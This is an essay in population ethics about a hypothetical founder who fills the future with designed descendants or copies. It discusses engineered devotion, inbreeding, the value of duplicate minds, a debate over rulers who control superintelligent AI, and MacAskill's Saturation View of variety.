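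### Descendants who adore the founder by design

A founder might choose descendants who admire their ancestor and enjoy serving. In *The Future of Human Nature*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to the milder practice of letting parents choose their children's genes for any purpose beyond preventing serious disease or impairment.

Habermas thought that people owe one another respect as equals, each free to shape her own life. A daughter who learns that her parents selected her genes to make her an athlete may find it hard to see herself as their equal, or as the author of her own life. She can't contest their choice of her genes in the way she can contest how they raised her.

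In *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, McConnell (2010) groups Habermas with C. S. Lewis and Paul Ramsey, who had similar fears about parents determining their children's futures. McConnell tries to explain why such objections resonate with so many people, but argues that they fail.

Habermas's argument has weak points. Genes rarely dictate a career, so a boy whose parents made him tall can refuse to play basketball, even if people expect him to play. Six hours of violin practice a day might shape a child more than extra height would. Habermas also allows parents to prevent disease because they can presume the child would agree, and many enhancements would pass the same test.

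These replies don't work as well for descendants who are designed to adore the founder. The tall boy can use his own judgement to decide whether to play basketball, but built-in devotion affects the judgement a descendant would need to object to it. She would no doubt agree to having been made this way, but the founder designed her to agree.

*Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) argues that artificial minds could deserve as much moral consideration as humans, because two beings can deserve different degrees of consideration only if they differ in some relevant way, and some possible artificial minds would not differ from us in any relevant way. This argument would also cover unusual descendants.

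They propose four guidelines for anyone who designs minds. The first is to avoid doing anything that a reasonable and widely held moral theory would regard as heinous, even if the designer prefers another theory. For example, some utilitarian theories might permit people to create and enslave rational beings if doing so produced more pleasure than pain overall. The designer should still refrain, because theories based on individual rights regard this as monstrous. Nor should the designer create a being that suffers far more than it enjoys, even if some rights-based theory allows it.

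Another guideline is not to create beings whose moral status is seriously unclear, because we may let real people die to save unconscious machines, or enslave and murder conscious beings we take for machines. This applies to a founder who wants software descendants. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so the founder could end up with a very large number of descendants who feel nothing.

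The remaining two guidelines are that minds with human-like moral status should have self-respect and should be free to explore values other than the ones their designers gave them. Schwitzgebel and Garza particularly want to rule out servants who would cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their creators. They expect people to find such servants tempting because disposable workers are convenient and their cheerfulness makes it easy to believe that nothing is wrong.

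One reason for caution is that creating such minds is usually optional, so little is lost by not creating them. A total utilitarian would disagree, because losing 10,000 good lives is a large loss. But instead of creating devoted servants or nobody, the founder could use the same resources to create descendants who are free to think badly of the founder.

The founder might also appeal to the non-identity problem, since these descendants wouldn't exist without the design. But Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that having made someone doesn't appreciably reduce what we owe her. They think it probably adds obligations that we wouldn't have to a stranger, just as parents owe more to their own children than to the neighbours'.

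### Whether a contented servant has a good life

These are mostly objections to what the founder does. It's a further question whether the servant's life is a good one for her.

If pleasure is all that makes a life good, a servant who enjoys every day lives as well as a free woman with the same feelings. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the servant also does well, because she wants to serve and does. On an objective-list theory, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them, and the servant's life may lack some of the most important ones, such as running her own affairs and understanding her own situation.

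A desire's origin isn't enough to make its satisfaction worthless, so a descendant's contentment can still count even if somebody else put it there. None of us chose our basic desires. Evolution gave most parents a fierce love for their children, though not for anyone's benefit in particular, and that love can be among the best things in their lives.

A better reason for doubt is that the servant's contentment can't respond to how her life is going. If a hospital started to underpay and humiliate a nurse who loves her work, she would become unhappy and might leave, so her present happiness is some evidence that the job is good for her. The servant would be just as happy if the founder worked her to death, so her happiness isn't evidence that her life is good.

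Her pleasure is still real, though, and we don't need to call her life worthless. If she has friends, interesting work and a long, healthy life, her life is probably well worth living, though probably less good than that of someone who has all this and could also leave. If she dies smiling after three days, her smile shouldn't reassure us that her life was good.

A future full of such people would also be hard to correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that societies often gave up cruelty towards a group because the group protested, went on strike and built movements. Beings who never complain, even about kinds of servitude that are bad for them, can't help anyone discover the mistake.

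### A family that marries itself

Inbreeding is a problem for a closed family that reproduces sexually. Geneticists measure it with a coefficient, *F*, the probability that a person's two copies of a gene both come from the same copy in a shared ancestor. Without earlier inbreeding, *F* is 1/16 for a child of first cousins and 1/4 for a child of a brother and sister.

If the founder and one partner start the family and nobody else may join, their children can have children only with one another. All the grandchildren then have an inbreeding coefficient (*F*) of 1/4, and later generations stay near that level if the family grows quickly. The founder could lower it to about 1/8 by having children with many unrelated partners, but the family would then descend from many more people.

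The harm comes mainly from gene variants that cause disease only in people with two copies. Suppose the founder carries one copy of such a variant and the partner carries none. About half their children will inherit it, and if the siblings have children with each other, about one in sixteen of the grandchildren will have two copies and be ill.

The Spanish Habsburgs, who ruled from 1516 to 1700, often married close relatives, including nieces. Álvarez, Ceballos and Quinteiro (2009), in *The Role of Inbreeding in the Extinction of a European Royal Dynasty*, reconstructed a family tree of more than 3,000 people and found that the inbreeding coefficient *F* rose from 0.025 for Philip I to 0.254 for Charles II, who was severely disabled and died without children after two marriages. Our founding couple's grandchildren would be about as inbred as Charles II.

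Of the 34 children born to the royal family between 1527 and 1661, ten (29 per cent) died before their first birthday and 17 before their tenth. In Spanish villages of the period, about 20 per cent of infants died in their first year, although their families were presumably less well fed. Álvarez and colleagues estimated that inbreeding at the level of first cousins reduced survival to age ten by 17.8 per cent, give or take 12.3 points. If the effect compounds, an *F* of 1/4 would reduce survival by more than half.

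That last figure is a rough extrapolation from an uncertain estimate based on a small number of families. Álvarez and colleagues also suggested that two inherited disorders could explain most of Charles's symptoms, but they were speculating from historical descriptions. Better medicine would save many children whom seventeenth-century doctors couldn't. Some of the harmful variants would also become rarer over the generations, though only because people with two copies died or had no children.

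Cloning would avoid further inbreeding, because a clone has the founder's own pairs of genes and is therefore no more inbred than the founder was. Gene editing could remove harmful variants before anyone inherited them, if geneticists knew which ones were harmful. However, an infection or a late-acting defect that was dangerous to one clone would probably be dangerous to all of them.

### Friends who are nearly the same person

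Much of what makes life good comes from other people, and the founder's copies would mostly have one another. A reader commenting on an article in Forethought's newsletter considers a world that contains only duplicates of the happiest person from a varied population. If the duplicates seem to have a husband and a circle of friends, those people don't exist and the relationships are fake. If the duplicates aren't being deceived, they know only one another, and the reader expects them to be much less happy because they never meet anyone different.

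The objection that the descendants' relationships would be fake applies only to duplicates whose experiences of other people are false. Near copies who actually met could have real friendships. They might understand each other unusually well, as many identical twins do.

It is harder to say whether the founder's copies would be bored, partly because twins, unlike the copies, also have other people to talk to. Shared tastes would make the copies easy company, but they would be less helpful when one of them made a mistake, since the others would probably have made it too. If the founder was shy, few of them might start conversations.

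Love for a particular person seems possible among near copies, as long as they live separately enough to have histories of their own. Suppose Ruth loves Ben for his patience and his jokes, and a thousand near copies are just as patient and tell the same jokes. Ruth has still spent thirty years with Ben and not with the others. Similarly, parents of identical twins don't see one twin as a replacement for the other.

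So the comment's strongest point is that the copies might find life less interesting and surprising among people so much like themselves. If this lowered each copy's welfare by more than Family's lead of one unit per person, Mixed would be better on the total view. The copies themselves would be worse off, whether or not variety is also valuable in itself.

### How a secure ruler might behave

So a great deal depends on the founder's character. In 2026, two writers on an online forum debated how people would fare if one person or a few people controlled a superintelligent AI.

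The optimist argued that most people wish others well more than they wish them harm, and act on that goodwill when they feel safe. Past rulers didn't feel safe, because they and their families could be tortured and killed if they lost power. They also had material reasons for cruelty. Russian nobles would have ruined themselves by freeing their serfs, and Leopold II's agents in the Congo wanted rubber. Other disasters came from bad information. One Soviet regional chief promised to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that output suffered for years.

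A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, would not need anyone's labour and could get truthful advice from it. Making everybody rich would cost almost nothing. The optimist also expected such a ruler to become kinder over decades or centuries of reflection.

The sceptic thought that treatment gets worse as the difference in power grows. For example, Leopold II was good to the Belgians while brutalising the Congolese. Rulers can also mistreat people whose labour they don't need, as the early United States did when it drove Native Americans off their land. A ruler might impose an ideology, or choose an AI that never disagrees and drift into self-worship. A ruler with resources to spare for favourite creatures might make new ones and discard the people who already existed.

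That last possibility is close to what the founder does in Family. It's frightening for the excluded people, but less so for the descendants, who are the new favourites. Still, they might disappoint the founder and be replaced in turn.

The optimist's hope that reflection will help depends on the ruler wanting to be corrected. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that politicians today pick advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong. They were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it. A founder who has already decided that the future should consist of one family may not want to be corrected.

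Neither writer has direct evidence, because nobody has ever held power that no one else could threaten. The sceptic draws evidence from rulers who had rivals and needed money, while the optimist guesses how people would change in conditions that nobody has experienced.

The optimist put the chance of a truly horrible ruler at between 1 and 10 per cent, but admitted to being very uncertain. Even if that range is right, the expected outcome also depends on how horrible the ruler would be. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the descendants each have a welfare level of 12, a 10 per cent chance that the same number of them have a level of −108 would bring their expected welfare down to zero.

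## Does each identical copy add value?

If the 10,000 members of a family all live well but are exact copies of each other, the family may contain one good life repeated 10,000 times rather than 10,000 separate good lives. Some people doubt that the repetitions add any value.

The copies stay exact only if everything they see, feel and think matches from the moment they come into existence. Suppose the founder manages this and each copy has a welfare of 12. The founder's own welfare is 10, so the copies match one another but share only the founder's past. To say what their lives are worth together, we first need to know how many experiences they have between them.

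### One experience or two

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same physical state produce two experiences or only one. He calls the first view *Duplication* and the second *Unification*.

The founder gave up 990 units of welfare to create the copies, who have 120,000 units under Duplication but 12 under Unification. So on the total view, creating the copies is far better than the luxuries of Estate if Duplication is true, and worse if Unification is true.

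Bostrom argues for Duplication by considering somebody who is about to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so there's no objection to making it based on how anyone feels. Unification would also imply that torturing a man does no harm if a brain elsewhere is already in the state that the torture would produce.

Such a brain may well exist. If the universe is infinite, as many cosmologists suspect, chance will produce every possible state of a human brain somewhere. If Unification is true, nothing we do could then add pain or pleasure to the universe, because every possible experience would occur anyway. Your brain might start producing experiences at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that no other brain is ever in, and stop at 10:34.

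Bostrom also thinks that Unification would undermine science. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure the radiation left over from the Big Bang and get the wrong temperature because of a faulty instrument or a hallucination. We trust our reading of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero because far fewer observers would see 2.7 if the true figure were 3.1. But if identical experiences count only once, the mistaken readings are as numerous as the correct ones, and seeing 2.7 gives us no evidence about the true temperature.

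The only defender of Unification Bostrom could find was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps matching pieces, one pair at a time, until all the matter has changed ends. If you were one of the brains, you would seem to have ended up at the other end without ever crossing the table, so Zuboff concluded that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about who you are. There is a brain at each end throughout the operation, and each can have its own experience.

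Bostrom's case is strong, but it can't settle the founder's question alone. He suggests that the ethical consequences of Duplication are part of what the claim means, since otherwise a physicalist could dismiss the dispute as merely verbal. If we accept Duplication partly because a second agony would matter, we can't use it to prove that a second happy life matters. We have to judge that case directly, and many people find it less obvious. But the number of experiences can't depend on whether they are pleasant, so someone who accepts that there are two pains must also accept that there are two pleasures, and needs some other reason to give them only the value of one.

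Bostrom also separates the number of experiences from the number of people, since two people might literally share one experience. A believer in Unification could therefore still reach 120,000 by counting each person for whom the experience is good. This is plausible when people share only a little, since a single toothache that you and a friend somehow shared would be bad for both of you. It's less plausible for copies who share everything, because none of them has anything of their own for the shared experience to affect.

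### Splitting a mind down the middle

If copying a mind creates a second stream of experience, that stream should begin at some point. Bostrom looks for that point by imagining one computer slowly being turned into two. The computer is made of copper wires and runs a program that produces a conscious mind and its simulated surroundings.

We can imagine a plane running lengthwise through each wire and every other component of a computer, with no current crossing it. We then put a thin sheet of insulation along each plane and pull the halves apart until there are two complete computers, far from each other.

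On Duplication, the one stream of experience at the start has become two by the end. Neither imagining a plane nor moving halves that were already insulated from each other can have created the second stream, so it must have begun when the halves were insulated. Before that, current could have bypassed a blockage in one half by flowing through the other. Afterwards, the halves could have behaved differently if they had received different inputs, even though they didn't.

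In Bostrom's idealised model, the strength of the current doesn't affect the computation, so a founder with 10,000 copies could insulate the copies' wires and have 20,000 without using more electricity. On the total view, that would be worth another 120,000 units, although nobody would notice any change. This is an odd result, but nobody here notices when a new person comes into existence on a distant planet either, and we don't usually think her happiness counts for less because of that.

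The duplication can also be partial. Duplicating one tiny component at a time doesn't change experience if the signals rejoin immediately, because a single component is too simple to feel anything. A larger section that runs separately for long enough produces a fragment of a second stream of experience, such as an extra hour of listening to a concert.

A mind might also be partial because its parts are unreliable. Suppose that every component has a 99 per cent chance of responding correctly, and that during one lucky run they all do. If the components had been perfectly reliable, the run would have produced a mind. If they had responded completely at random and matched the program by luck, the run would only have looked like a mind. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience suddenly vanishes at some exact level of reliability in between. He suggests that experience can come in fractional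 quantities, such as 0.85 of a mind, which feels exactly the same from the inside as a whole one. If each of the founder's 10,000 copies had 0.85 of a mind, each would count for less, and their welfare would total 102,000 units.

Some people draw the opposite lesson from cases like these. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes an "Ignore-Copies" view, on which the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined and so can't matter. That doesn't seem to follow, because we can often tell which of two numbers is larger without knowing either exactly. A party with about a hundred guests has more than a party with one, even if somebody standing in the doorway makes the exact number unclear.

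The same post raises a possible problem with ignoring copies. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. Physicists who accept this interpretation have to explain why we should expect some results more than others, and according to the post, the Ignore-Copies view seriously undermines some of the most appealing explanations. This matters only to people who accept many worlds, but it resembles Bostrom's worry about measuring radiation.

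### A different number on each door

On Unification, the copies' total welfare is 12 times the number of *different* lives among them. If half the copies drink from a red cup and half from a blue one, the total is 24. If the founder paints a different number on each copy's front door, and the copies never forget their numbers, there are 10,000 different lives and the total is 120,000.

The difference between the copies has to last for each copy to add its full value, because Unification counts stretches of experience that match exactly only once. Suppose 10,000 copies each gain 0.2 units a year for 60 years, and their lives differ only in the final year. The first 59 years count once, for 11.8 units, while the final year counts 10,000 times, for 2,000 units.

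It's hard to believe that painting numbers on the copies' doors could be worth 119,988 units of welfare, since the copies enjoy their lives just as much without the numbers. To find out whether a copy's happiness mattered, we would ask what it was like for him. It would be strange if the answer also depended on what was painted on his neighbours' doors.

A believer in Unification could say that copies with different door numbers still share every part of their experience except the sight of the number. The total would then rise only slightly above 12, and the sudden jump would disappear. But this reply also applies to people who aren't copies. If two strangers felt exactly the same stab of toothache, they would have one toothache between them, and a dentist who treated only one of them would relieve no pain. Perhaps no two toothaches are ever exactly alike, or experiences don't divide neatly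 into parts, but the reason to treat the second patient shouldn't depend on that.

### Whether another run is worth having

Someone can accept Duplication and still think that extra copies add no value, an attitude that *Replication Ethics* (2017) calls *replication futility*. Suppose a computer simulates Alice's whole life twice, and she appreciates her life each time. On this view, the second run adds nothing, even for her, because the universe already contained her life after the first. The strongest version also holds that the two runs amount to only one set of experiences, but replication futility doesn't depend on that.

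In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, Schwitzgebel (2023) sets out a wider range of positions. He imagines a universe that begins with a Big Bang and eventually collapses. It could then end, repeat identically once, or repeat identically forever. On *Linear Value*, two runs are twice as good as one. On *Diminishing Returns*, a second run adds value, but less than the first. On *Equal Value*, a second run adds nothing, and on *Loss of Value*, two runs are worse than one.

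We can apply the same four views to the founder's copies. Schwitzgebel doesn't give a formula, so the figures for Diminishing Returns and Loss of Value depend on illustrative assumptions.

| View | What each copy adds | Total for 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Value | 12 | 120,000 |
| Diminishing Returns, with a floor | 12, 6, 4, 3 and so on, but never less than 1 | about 10,025 |
| Diminishing Returns, without a floor | 12, 6, 4, 3 and so on | about 117 |
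| Equal Value | 12 for the first, nothing for the rest | 12 |
| Loss of Value | 12 for the first, −0.01 for each of the rest | about −88 |

If the 9,999 repetitions add about 0.1 units each on average, the copies are worth more than the 990 units the founder gave up. Since 0.1 units is less than 1 per cent of what the first copy adds, a person can discount repetition heavily and still prefer the copies to Estate.

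Schwitzgebel argues against Equal Value and Loss of Value with the example of an imaginary goldfish that swims round a ring-shaped pool every two minutes but remembers only the last thirty seconds. On every lap it sees the same reeds and greets the same fish, and it enjoys them as if they were new. If we stopped the goldfish and explained that it had done all this before, it would still want to see what was round the next bend. Schwitzgebel thinks the goldfish would be right to want this, and that we would harm it by stopping it.

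The example works well against the idea that repetition makes an experience less valuable to whoever is having it. It's less decisive for the founder, because the goldfish already exists and wants to carry on, while a copy that hasn't been made has no wants. Someone who sees no value in adding happy people can let the goldfish keep swimming and still decline to make even one copy. But if the first copy's life adds value because it is good for him, the second copy's life does too, because it is just as good for him.

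The remaining idea is that uniqueness is valuable. If there were two *Mona Lisas*, each would be worth less than a single one, and if there were a billion, none would be worth much. Schwitzgebel wonders whether this is only a habit of thought we picked up from markets, where scarce things cost more. He grants that the first time may be special, which is why he allows for Diminishing Returns.

A painting is for other people to look at, so it makes sense that they would tire of seeing it everywhere. The copies aren't on display, and each one's breakfast tastes the same however many others are eating it. They might be upset to learn that they had 9,999 duplicates. If this lowered each copy's welfare from 12 to 10, total value would fall by 20,000 units on Linear Value, but this would be because the copies were less happy, not because uniqueness has value of its own.

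Equal Value is much harder to accept when the lives are bad. It implies that a founder who had already made one copy with a welfare of −50 could make 9,999 more without making the outcome worse. To avoid this, someone might count every repeated pain in full but count repeated pleasures only once. Suppose each of the 10,000 copies has 20 units of pleasure and 8 of pain, for a welfare of 12. The pleasures then add up to 20 and the pains to 80,000, so a population in which everyone is glad to be alive has a value of −79,980. Any view that discounts repeated pleasures much more than repeated pains has a similar problem.

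An infinite universe would cause problems for all these views. Schwitzgebel thinks it likely that such a universe contains endless near-duplicates of everyone. Equal Value would then seem to imply that the founder can't add any value even by choosing Mixed, since people just like those 10,000 already live elsewhere. Linear Value has a similar problem, because adding 120,000 to an infinite total leaves it infinite. Schwitzgebel suggests discounting distant effects or limiting the range of consequences we consider, though he admits that no way of doing so is entirely elegant. A defender of Equal Value can do this too, by asking only whether a life repeats one within our reach. A defender of Unification can't, because Unification is a claim about how many experiences there are, and that number doesn't depend on distance.

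### Trenches and gambles

Writers on an online forum have tried to find out what extra copies are worth by asking what people would give up or risk for them. In one thought experiment, you learn that you and everyone else live in a simulation running in a hundred identical copies. The owners are short of money and give you a choice. You can shut down 99 copies and keep one for certain, or accept a 1 per cent chance of keeping all hundred and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all.

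Both options leave one surviving copy on average, so they are equally good under Linear Value. The writer preferred to keep one copy for certain and guessed that most people would too. He took this as a sign that extra copies add little value as long as one survives.

Other readers suggested different explanations. One pointed out that if your copies are separate people, you personally have a 1 per cent chance of surviving under either option, but if living on through a copy counts as survival, the safe option guarantees it. Anyone with the slightest doubt about which is true should therefore choose the safe option. People may also want humanity to continue, whatever they think each copy's welfare is worth. At least one reader thought the gamble was obviously right, because the safe option guarantees that 99 copies will die.

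Another reader asked us to suppose that somebody else will keep 50 more copies running whatever we choose, and thought it would then be more reasonable to be indifferent between our options. The extra copies remove the fear of losing everyone, but indifference in this case can't show that Linear Value is true, because the options are also equally good under Equal Value, as at least one copy survives in both. Only someone who believes in Diminishing Returns still has a reason to choose the safer option.

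In a second discussion, the writer asked how long readers would dig a trench with a pickaxe, under a harsh taskmaster, to create one extra copy of themselves in a separate world that could never affect their own. He also asked whether ten copies would be ten times as good. Some readers said a copy who never diverged from them would be worth nothing, because it would *be* them. One refused to give up even a day. Another thought one spare copy would be worth some work but further copies would matter less. Another wanted at least eleven, provided they could meet and take up different kinds of work.

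These opinions come from people who chose to comment, so we can't infer from them how common each position is. The question also measures what someone would sacrifice rather than how good the result would be. A man might refuse to spend a day digging to bring a happy stranger into existence on a distant planet, and still agree that the stranger's life would be good.

### How long copies stay exact

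The reader who wanted eleven copies with different jobs wanted near copies, and nearly anyone who made identical copies would soon have near copies instead. *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) describes a man called Bob who becomes two men, Bob0 and Bob1. Even if their lives differ only in that one sees a 0 and the other a 1 in otherwise identical experiments, the digits will remind them of different things. Their moods will then differ slightly, and so will their actions.

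Copies with ordinary bodies would differ almost at once, since they can't all stand in the same place. The one nearest the window hears the rain, and the others learn of it from him. After a year they have different friends and different health problems.

To prevent this, the founder would need something like the arrangement Bostrom describes, in which identical, perfectly reliable computers run the same mind from the same starting point in the same simulated surroundings. Each copy would need its own sealed world. Two copies could meet only in a perfectly symmetrical room, where they would always start talking at the same moment and say the same thing.

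The sealed worlds would also make it hard to fill the future with only the founder's copies. If each copy has four friends and the friends are conscious, there are 10,000 exact copies of each friend too, and the founder's copies make up only a fifth of the population. If the friends aren't conscious, every copy spends his life alone without knowing it.

*New in Draft*, a post about the ethics of unusual artificial minds, places exact copying at one end of a range of ways to create someone. At the other end, two artificial parents blend their starting parameters, add some random variation, and slowly raise the resulting infant. In between, they might pick something like a ready-made adolescent from a library and alter it to their taste.

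A founder who wants copies for company, or to carry on the founder's work, has no reason to keep them identical and good reason to let them differ, because 10,000 people who can think only the same thoughts would all write the same book. Once the copies have their own jobs, friends and quarrels, neither Unification nor the claim that an exact repetition is worthless gives a reason to count fewer than 10,000 lives.

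## Does it matter if the descendants are much alike?

Ten thousand near copies with their own jobs and friends live separate lives, but those lives might still be very similar. Suppose every descendant grows up to be a contented painter of watercolours with a welfare of 12. They have different names and prefer different brushes, but nobody ever plays the cello, argues a case in court or sails round the world. Many people feel that this future lacks something, even if none of the painters would notice.

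### A thousand copies of Virgil

Plato, Plotinus and Aquinas all discussed versions of the idea that a world is better for containing many kinds of good things. It was one answer to the question of why God would create so many kinds of creature instead of only the best. The historian Arthur Lovejoy later named it the *principle of plenitude*.

Leibniz used the idea in his *Theodicy* (1710), a defence of God's goodness. Pierre Bayle had argued that a God who loved virtue would have made a world without vice. Leibniz replied that virtue is the noblest quality of created things but not the only good one, so a world with only virtue would contain less good. He wrote that Midas was less rich when he had only gold, and that it would be "superfluity, and poverty too" to fill a library with a thousand finely bound copies of Virgil, or to break all the china to drink only from gold cups.

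Leibniz's example of a library with a thousand copies of Virgil supports variety in the things people use, because the library's owner would get more from one Virgil and 999 other books. But the descendants are more like readers than books, and a reader who loves Virgil loses nothing when 9,999 other people love him too. The case for variety among the people themselves therefore needs a further argument.

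MacAskill's *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft that grew out of his work with Christian Tarsney, describes a moment of love or insight so wonderful that you would give up years of ordinary happiness to have it. In his example, a different moment would be very slightly better and take the same resources to produce, so the people of the future relive that one almost endlessly and the first never happens. This feels like a tremendous loss to MacAskill.

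He also thinks that most people given an extraordinarily long life wouldn't spend it repeating their best experience, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. Some philosophers judge an outcome by imagining one person who lives through everybody's life in turn. If that person would want variety, it seems that a population should have some.

A third argument is that the first instance of a good thing often has special value. Reaching the South Pole was a greater achievement the first time than the thousandth, and Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than any of its replicas. As an argument about lives, this is the weakest of the three, because the value of a happy afternoon by the sea doesn't depend on being first in the way an explorer's achievement does.

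### Why the usual theories favour uniformity

MacAskill compares two worlds with equally large populations. In *Variety*, everybody has a very good life, hardly any two people are alike, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In *Homogeneity*, everybody is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Almost every prominent theory in population ethics ranks Homogeneity higher, because almost every one includes two principles:

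- *Pareto*: if the same people exist in two outcomes, and one outcome is at least as good for all of them and better for some, then it is the better outcome.
- *Anonymity*, in a slightly broader form than before: if two outcomes contain the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

We can see how the proof works with three people, a painter at 10, a judge at 11 and a sailor at 12.

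1. Raise the painter and the judge to 12, but leave them a painter and a judge. By Pareto, the outcome is now better than it was.
2. Compare this improved trio with three identical sailors, each at 12. Both outcomes have three people at 12, so by Anonymity they are equally good.
3. The three identical sailors are therefore better than the original painter, judge and sailor.

The last step assumes only that if one outcome is exactly as good as a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is also better than the third. The same steps work for any number of people.

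Both principles hold under the total and average views, and under the critical-level and variable-value formulas. All of these calculate value from welfare levels alone, so two populations with the same welfare levels are equally valuable, even if one is more varied and contains a judge while the other doesn't.

On the total view, a fixed stock of resources should therefore go to the kind of life that produces the most welfare per unit, repeated as often as the resources allow. MacAskill calls this the *monoculture problem*. It doesn't give founders a reason to copy themselves, because their own kind of life is very unlikely to be the most efficient.

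### Near-duplicates that add less

MacAskill's alternative is the *Saturation View*. It sorts experiences into *types* by how they feel, how complex they are and what they are about. Welfare isn't part of a type, so two people can have the same type of experience and enjoy it to different degrees. Types can be more or less similar. Tasting one red wine is much like tasting another, but very different from proving a theorem.

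Each good experience adds welfare to its own type and, to a lesser extent, to similar types. The welfare that builds up at a type *s* is its *intensity*,

*I*(*s*) = Σ *u*ᵢ *σ*(*t*ᵢ, *s*),

where *u*ᵢ is the welfare of experience *i*, *t*ᵢ is its type, and *σ* measures how strongly it counts towards *s*. This is 1 for the experience's own type and falls to 0 for types that are different enough. A function *φ* then turns intensity into value. It climbs quickly at first, then more and more slowly towards a ceiling of 1. The value of a world is

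*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*⁺(*s*)) d*s* − ∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*⁻(*s*)) d*s*,

where *C*(*s*) is the most that type *s* can contribute, and the plus and minus signs mark good and bad experiences, which have separate totals.

MacAskill compares the range of types of experience to a colour wheel with a small lamp above each point. Each good experience brightens one lamp and its neighbours. The first few in a dark part of the wheel add a lot of light, but the thousandth adds hardly any.

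The draft includes a small worked model. Nine types form a three-by-three grid, and *φ*(*x*) is *x*/(*x* + 1). The middle type is for experiences with almost no welfare, positive or negative. An experience of any other type divides its welfare equally among its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. A type in the middle of one side has five neighbours, so an experience of that type divides its welfare among six cells.

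Suppose one person of such a type has a welfare of 12. Each of the six cells receives 2 units and scores 2/3, for a total of 4. A hundred such people put 200 units in each cell, for a total of 5.97. As more people of this type are added, the total approaches 6 but never reaches it. A population of a corner type, which has only three neighbours, can't exceed 4. A population that includes every type can approach 9.

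MacAskill distinguishes this from unification in a follow-up for readers of the draft, also titled *The Saturation View*. On the Saturation View, an exact copy of a life adds almost as much value as the original, and so does a copy with a slightly different shade of wallpaper. Further near-duplicates add less and less, and changing the wallpaper makes no real difference.

Nobody has discovered how far apart wine-tasting and theorem-proving are. MacAskill says the types and distances are, for now, mathematical devices for producing a theory with the results he wants. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that a theorist who chooses the types and distances to fit his own intuitions will naturally get the answers he hoped for. That description is fair, but it also applies to most of population ethics, where people choose a critical level or the shape of a curve by looking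 at what it implies. Because the types and distances are chosen to fit our intuitions about variety, the view's agreement with those intuitions can't count as independent support for them.

### Counting kinds in Family and Mixed

We can compare the new lives in Family and Mixed with a simpler formula. We treat each whole life as belonging to one type, ignore similarities between types, and let each type contribute *x*/(*x* + *k*), where *x* is the total welfare of everyone of that type. A type reaches half its maximum contribution when its total welfare equals the constant *k*. Within each population, every type has the same number of people.

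| New lives | Score if *k* = 1,000 | Score in millionths if *k* = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Family, one type | 0.99 | 119.99 |
| Family, 50 types | 35.3 | 120.00 |
| Family, 100 types | 54.5 | 120.00 |
| Mixed, one type | 0.99 | 109.99 |
| Mixed, 100 types | 52.4 | 110.00 |

With *k* at 1,000, a family of watercolourists is far worse than a mixed population with 100 ways of life. But the calculation doesn't include the number of lineages. A family as varied as the mixed population comes out ahead because its members live slightly better, and it needs only 93 ways of life to come out ahead. A hundred lineages that all took up watercolours would score no better than one family that did the same.

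When *k* is a billion, no type comes near its ceiling, so each unit of welfare counts almost equally, whatever its type. Family is then better than Mixed with 100 types, even if all of Family's members are alike. Mixed becomes better than a uniform Family only when *k* falls below about 1.3 million.

MacAskill would choose a very large *k*. He thinks the function should be almost straight until the near-duplicates are extremely numerous, and he supposes, as an illustration, that a type might need trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas to get halfway. By that standard, 10,000 watercolourists are no problem. But founders who filled the long-term future would have vastly more descendants, and the formula depends only on the ratio of *x* to *k*. If *k* is a billion, a family of ten billion people at 12 gets the same scores as our family of 10,000 when *k* is 1,000. The same degree of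 sameness can therefore be harmless in a small population but a serious loss in a much larger one.

Treating a whole life as one type also makes a uniform family look worse than it may be. A reader of Forethought's newsletter imagines copying a "master of all trades", whose life contains friendship, romance, sport, scholarship, art and moral effort. If we sort experiences, rather than whole lives, into types, as MacAskill prefers, ten thousand copies of this person would cover a great many types. They would still leave out whatever comes only from a lopsided life, such as a hermit's forty years of painting the same mountain. How much is lost depends on how finely we divide the types, and it's easy to divide them so finely that they differ only in how the same experiences are arranged.

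Another reason not to use whole lives is that doing so can favour unusual people. Suppose Family consists of 10,000 watercolourists and one hermit, all at 12, with *k* at 1,000. Raising the hermit by one unit adds 0.00098 to the score, while raising all 10,000 watercolourists by one unit each adds only 0.00063. We should apparently help the hermit, merely because he is unusual. MacAskill finds this favouritism implausible, and it is his main reason for counting experiences, which unusual and ordinary people largely share.

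The simple formula also allows the Repugnant Conclusion. If 1.3 million people at 0.1 units each led 10,000 different kinds of drab life, they would score 128, more than any Family with 120,000 units could. MacAskill therefore adds an assumption that barely good experiences can cover only a limited part of the landscape. He argues that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, don't come in barely good forms.

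Paolo Lammens, commenting on MacAskill's forum summary of *The Saturation View* (2026), calls this assumption wishful thinking, since drab lives might be at least as varied as wonderful ones. The assumption also doesn't cover lives that combine great joys with miseries almost as great, because these can contain every type of experience and still be barely worth living. MacAskill accepts that a huge population of such lives could be better than a smaller happy one, and says he doesn't find that repugnant.

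### How varied one family could become

A closed family starts with less genetic variety than the population around it, though the difference is smaller than one might guess. In 1972 the biologist Richard Lewontin estimated that about 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within populations rather than between them, so one community contains most of the variation found in the whole species.

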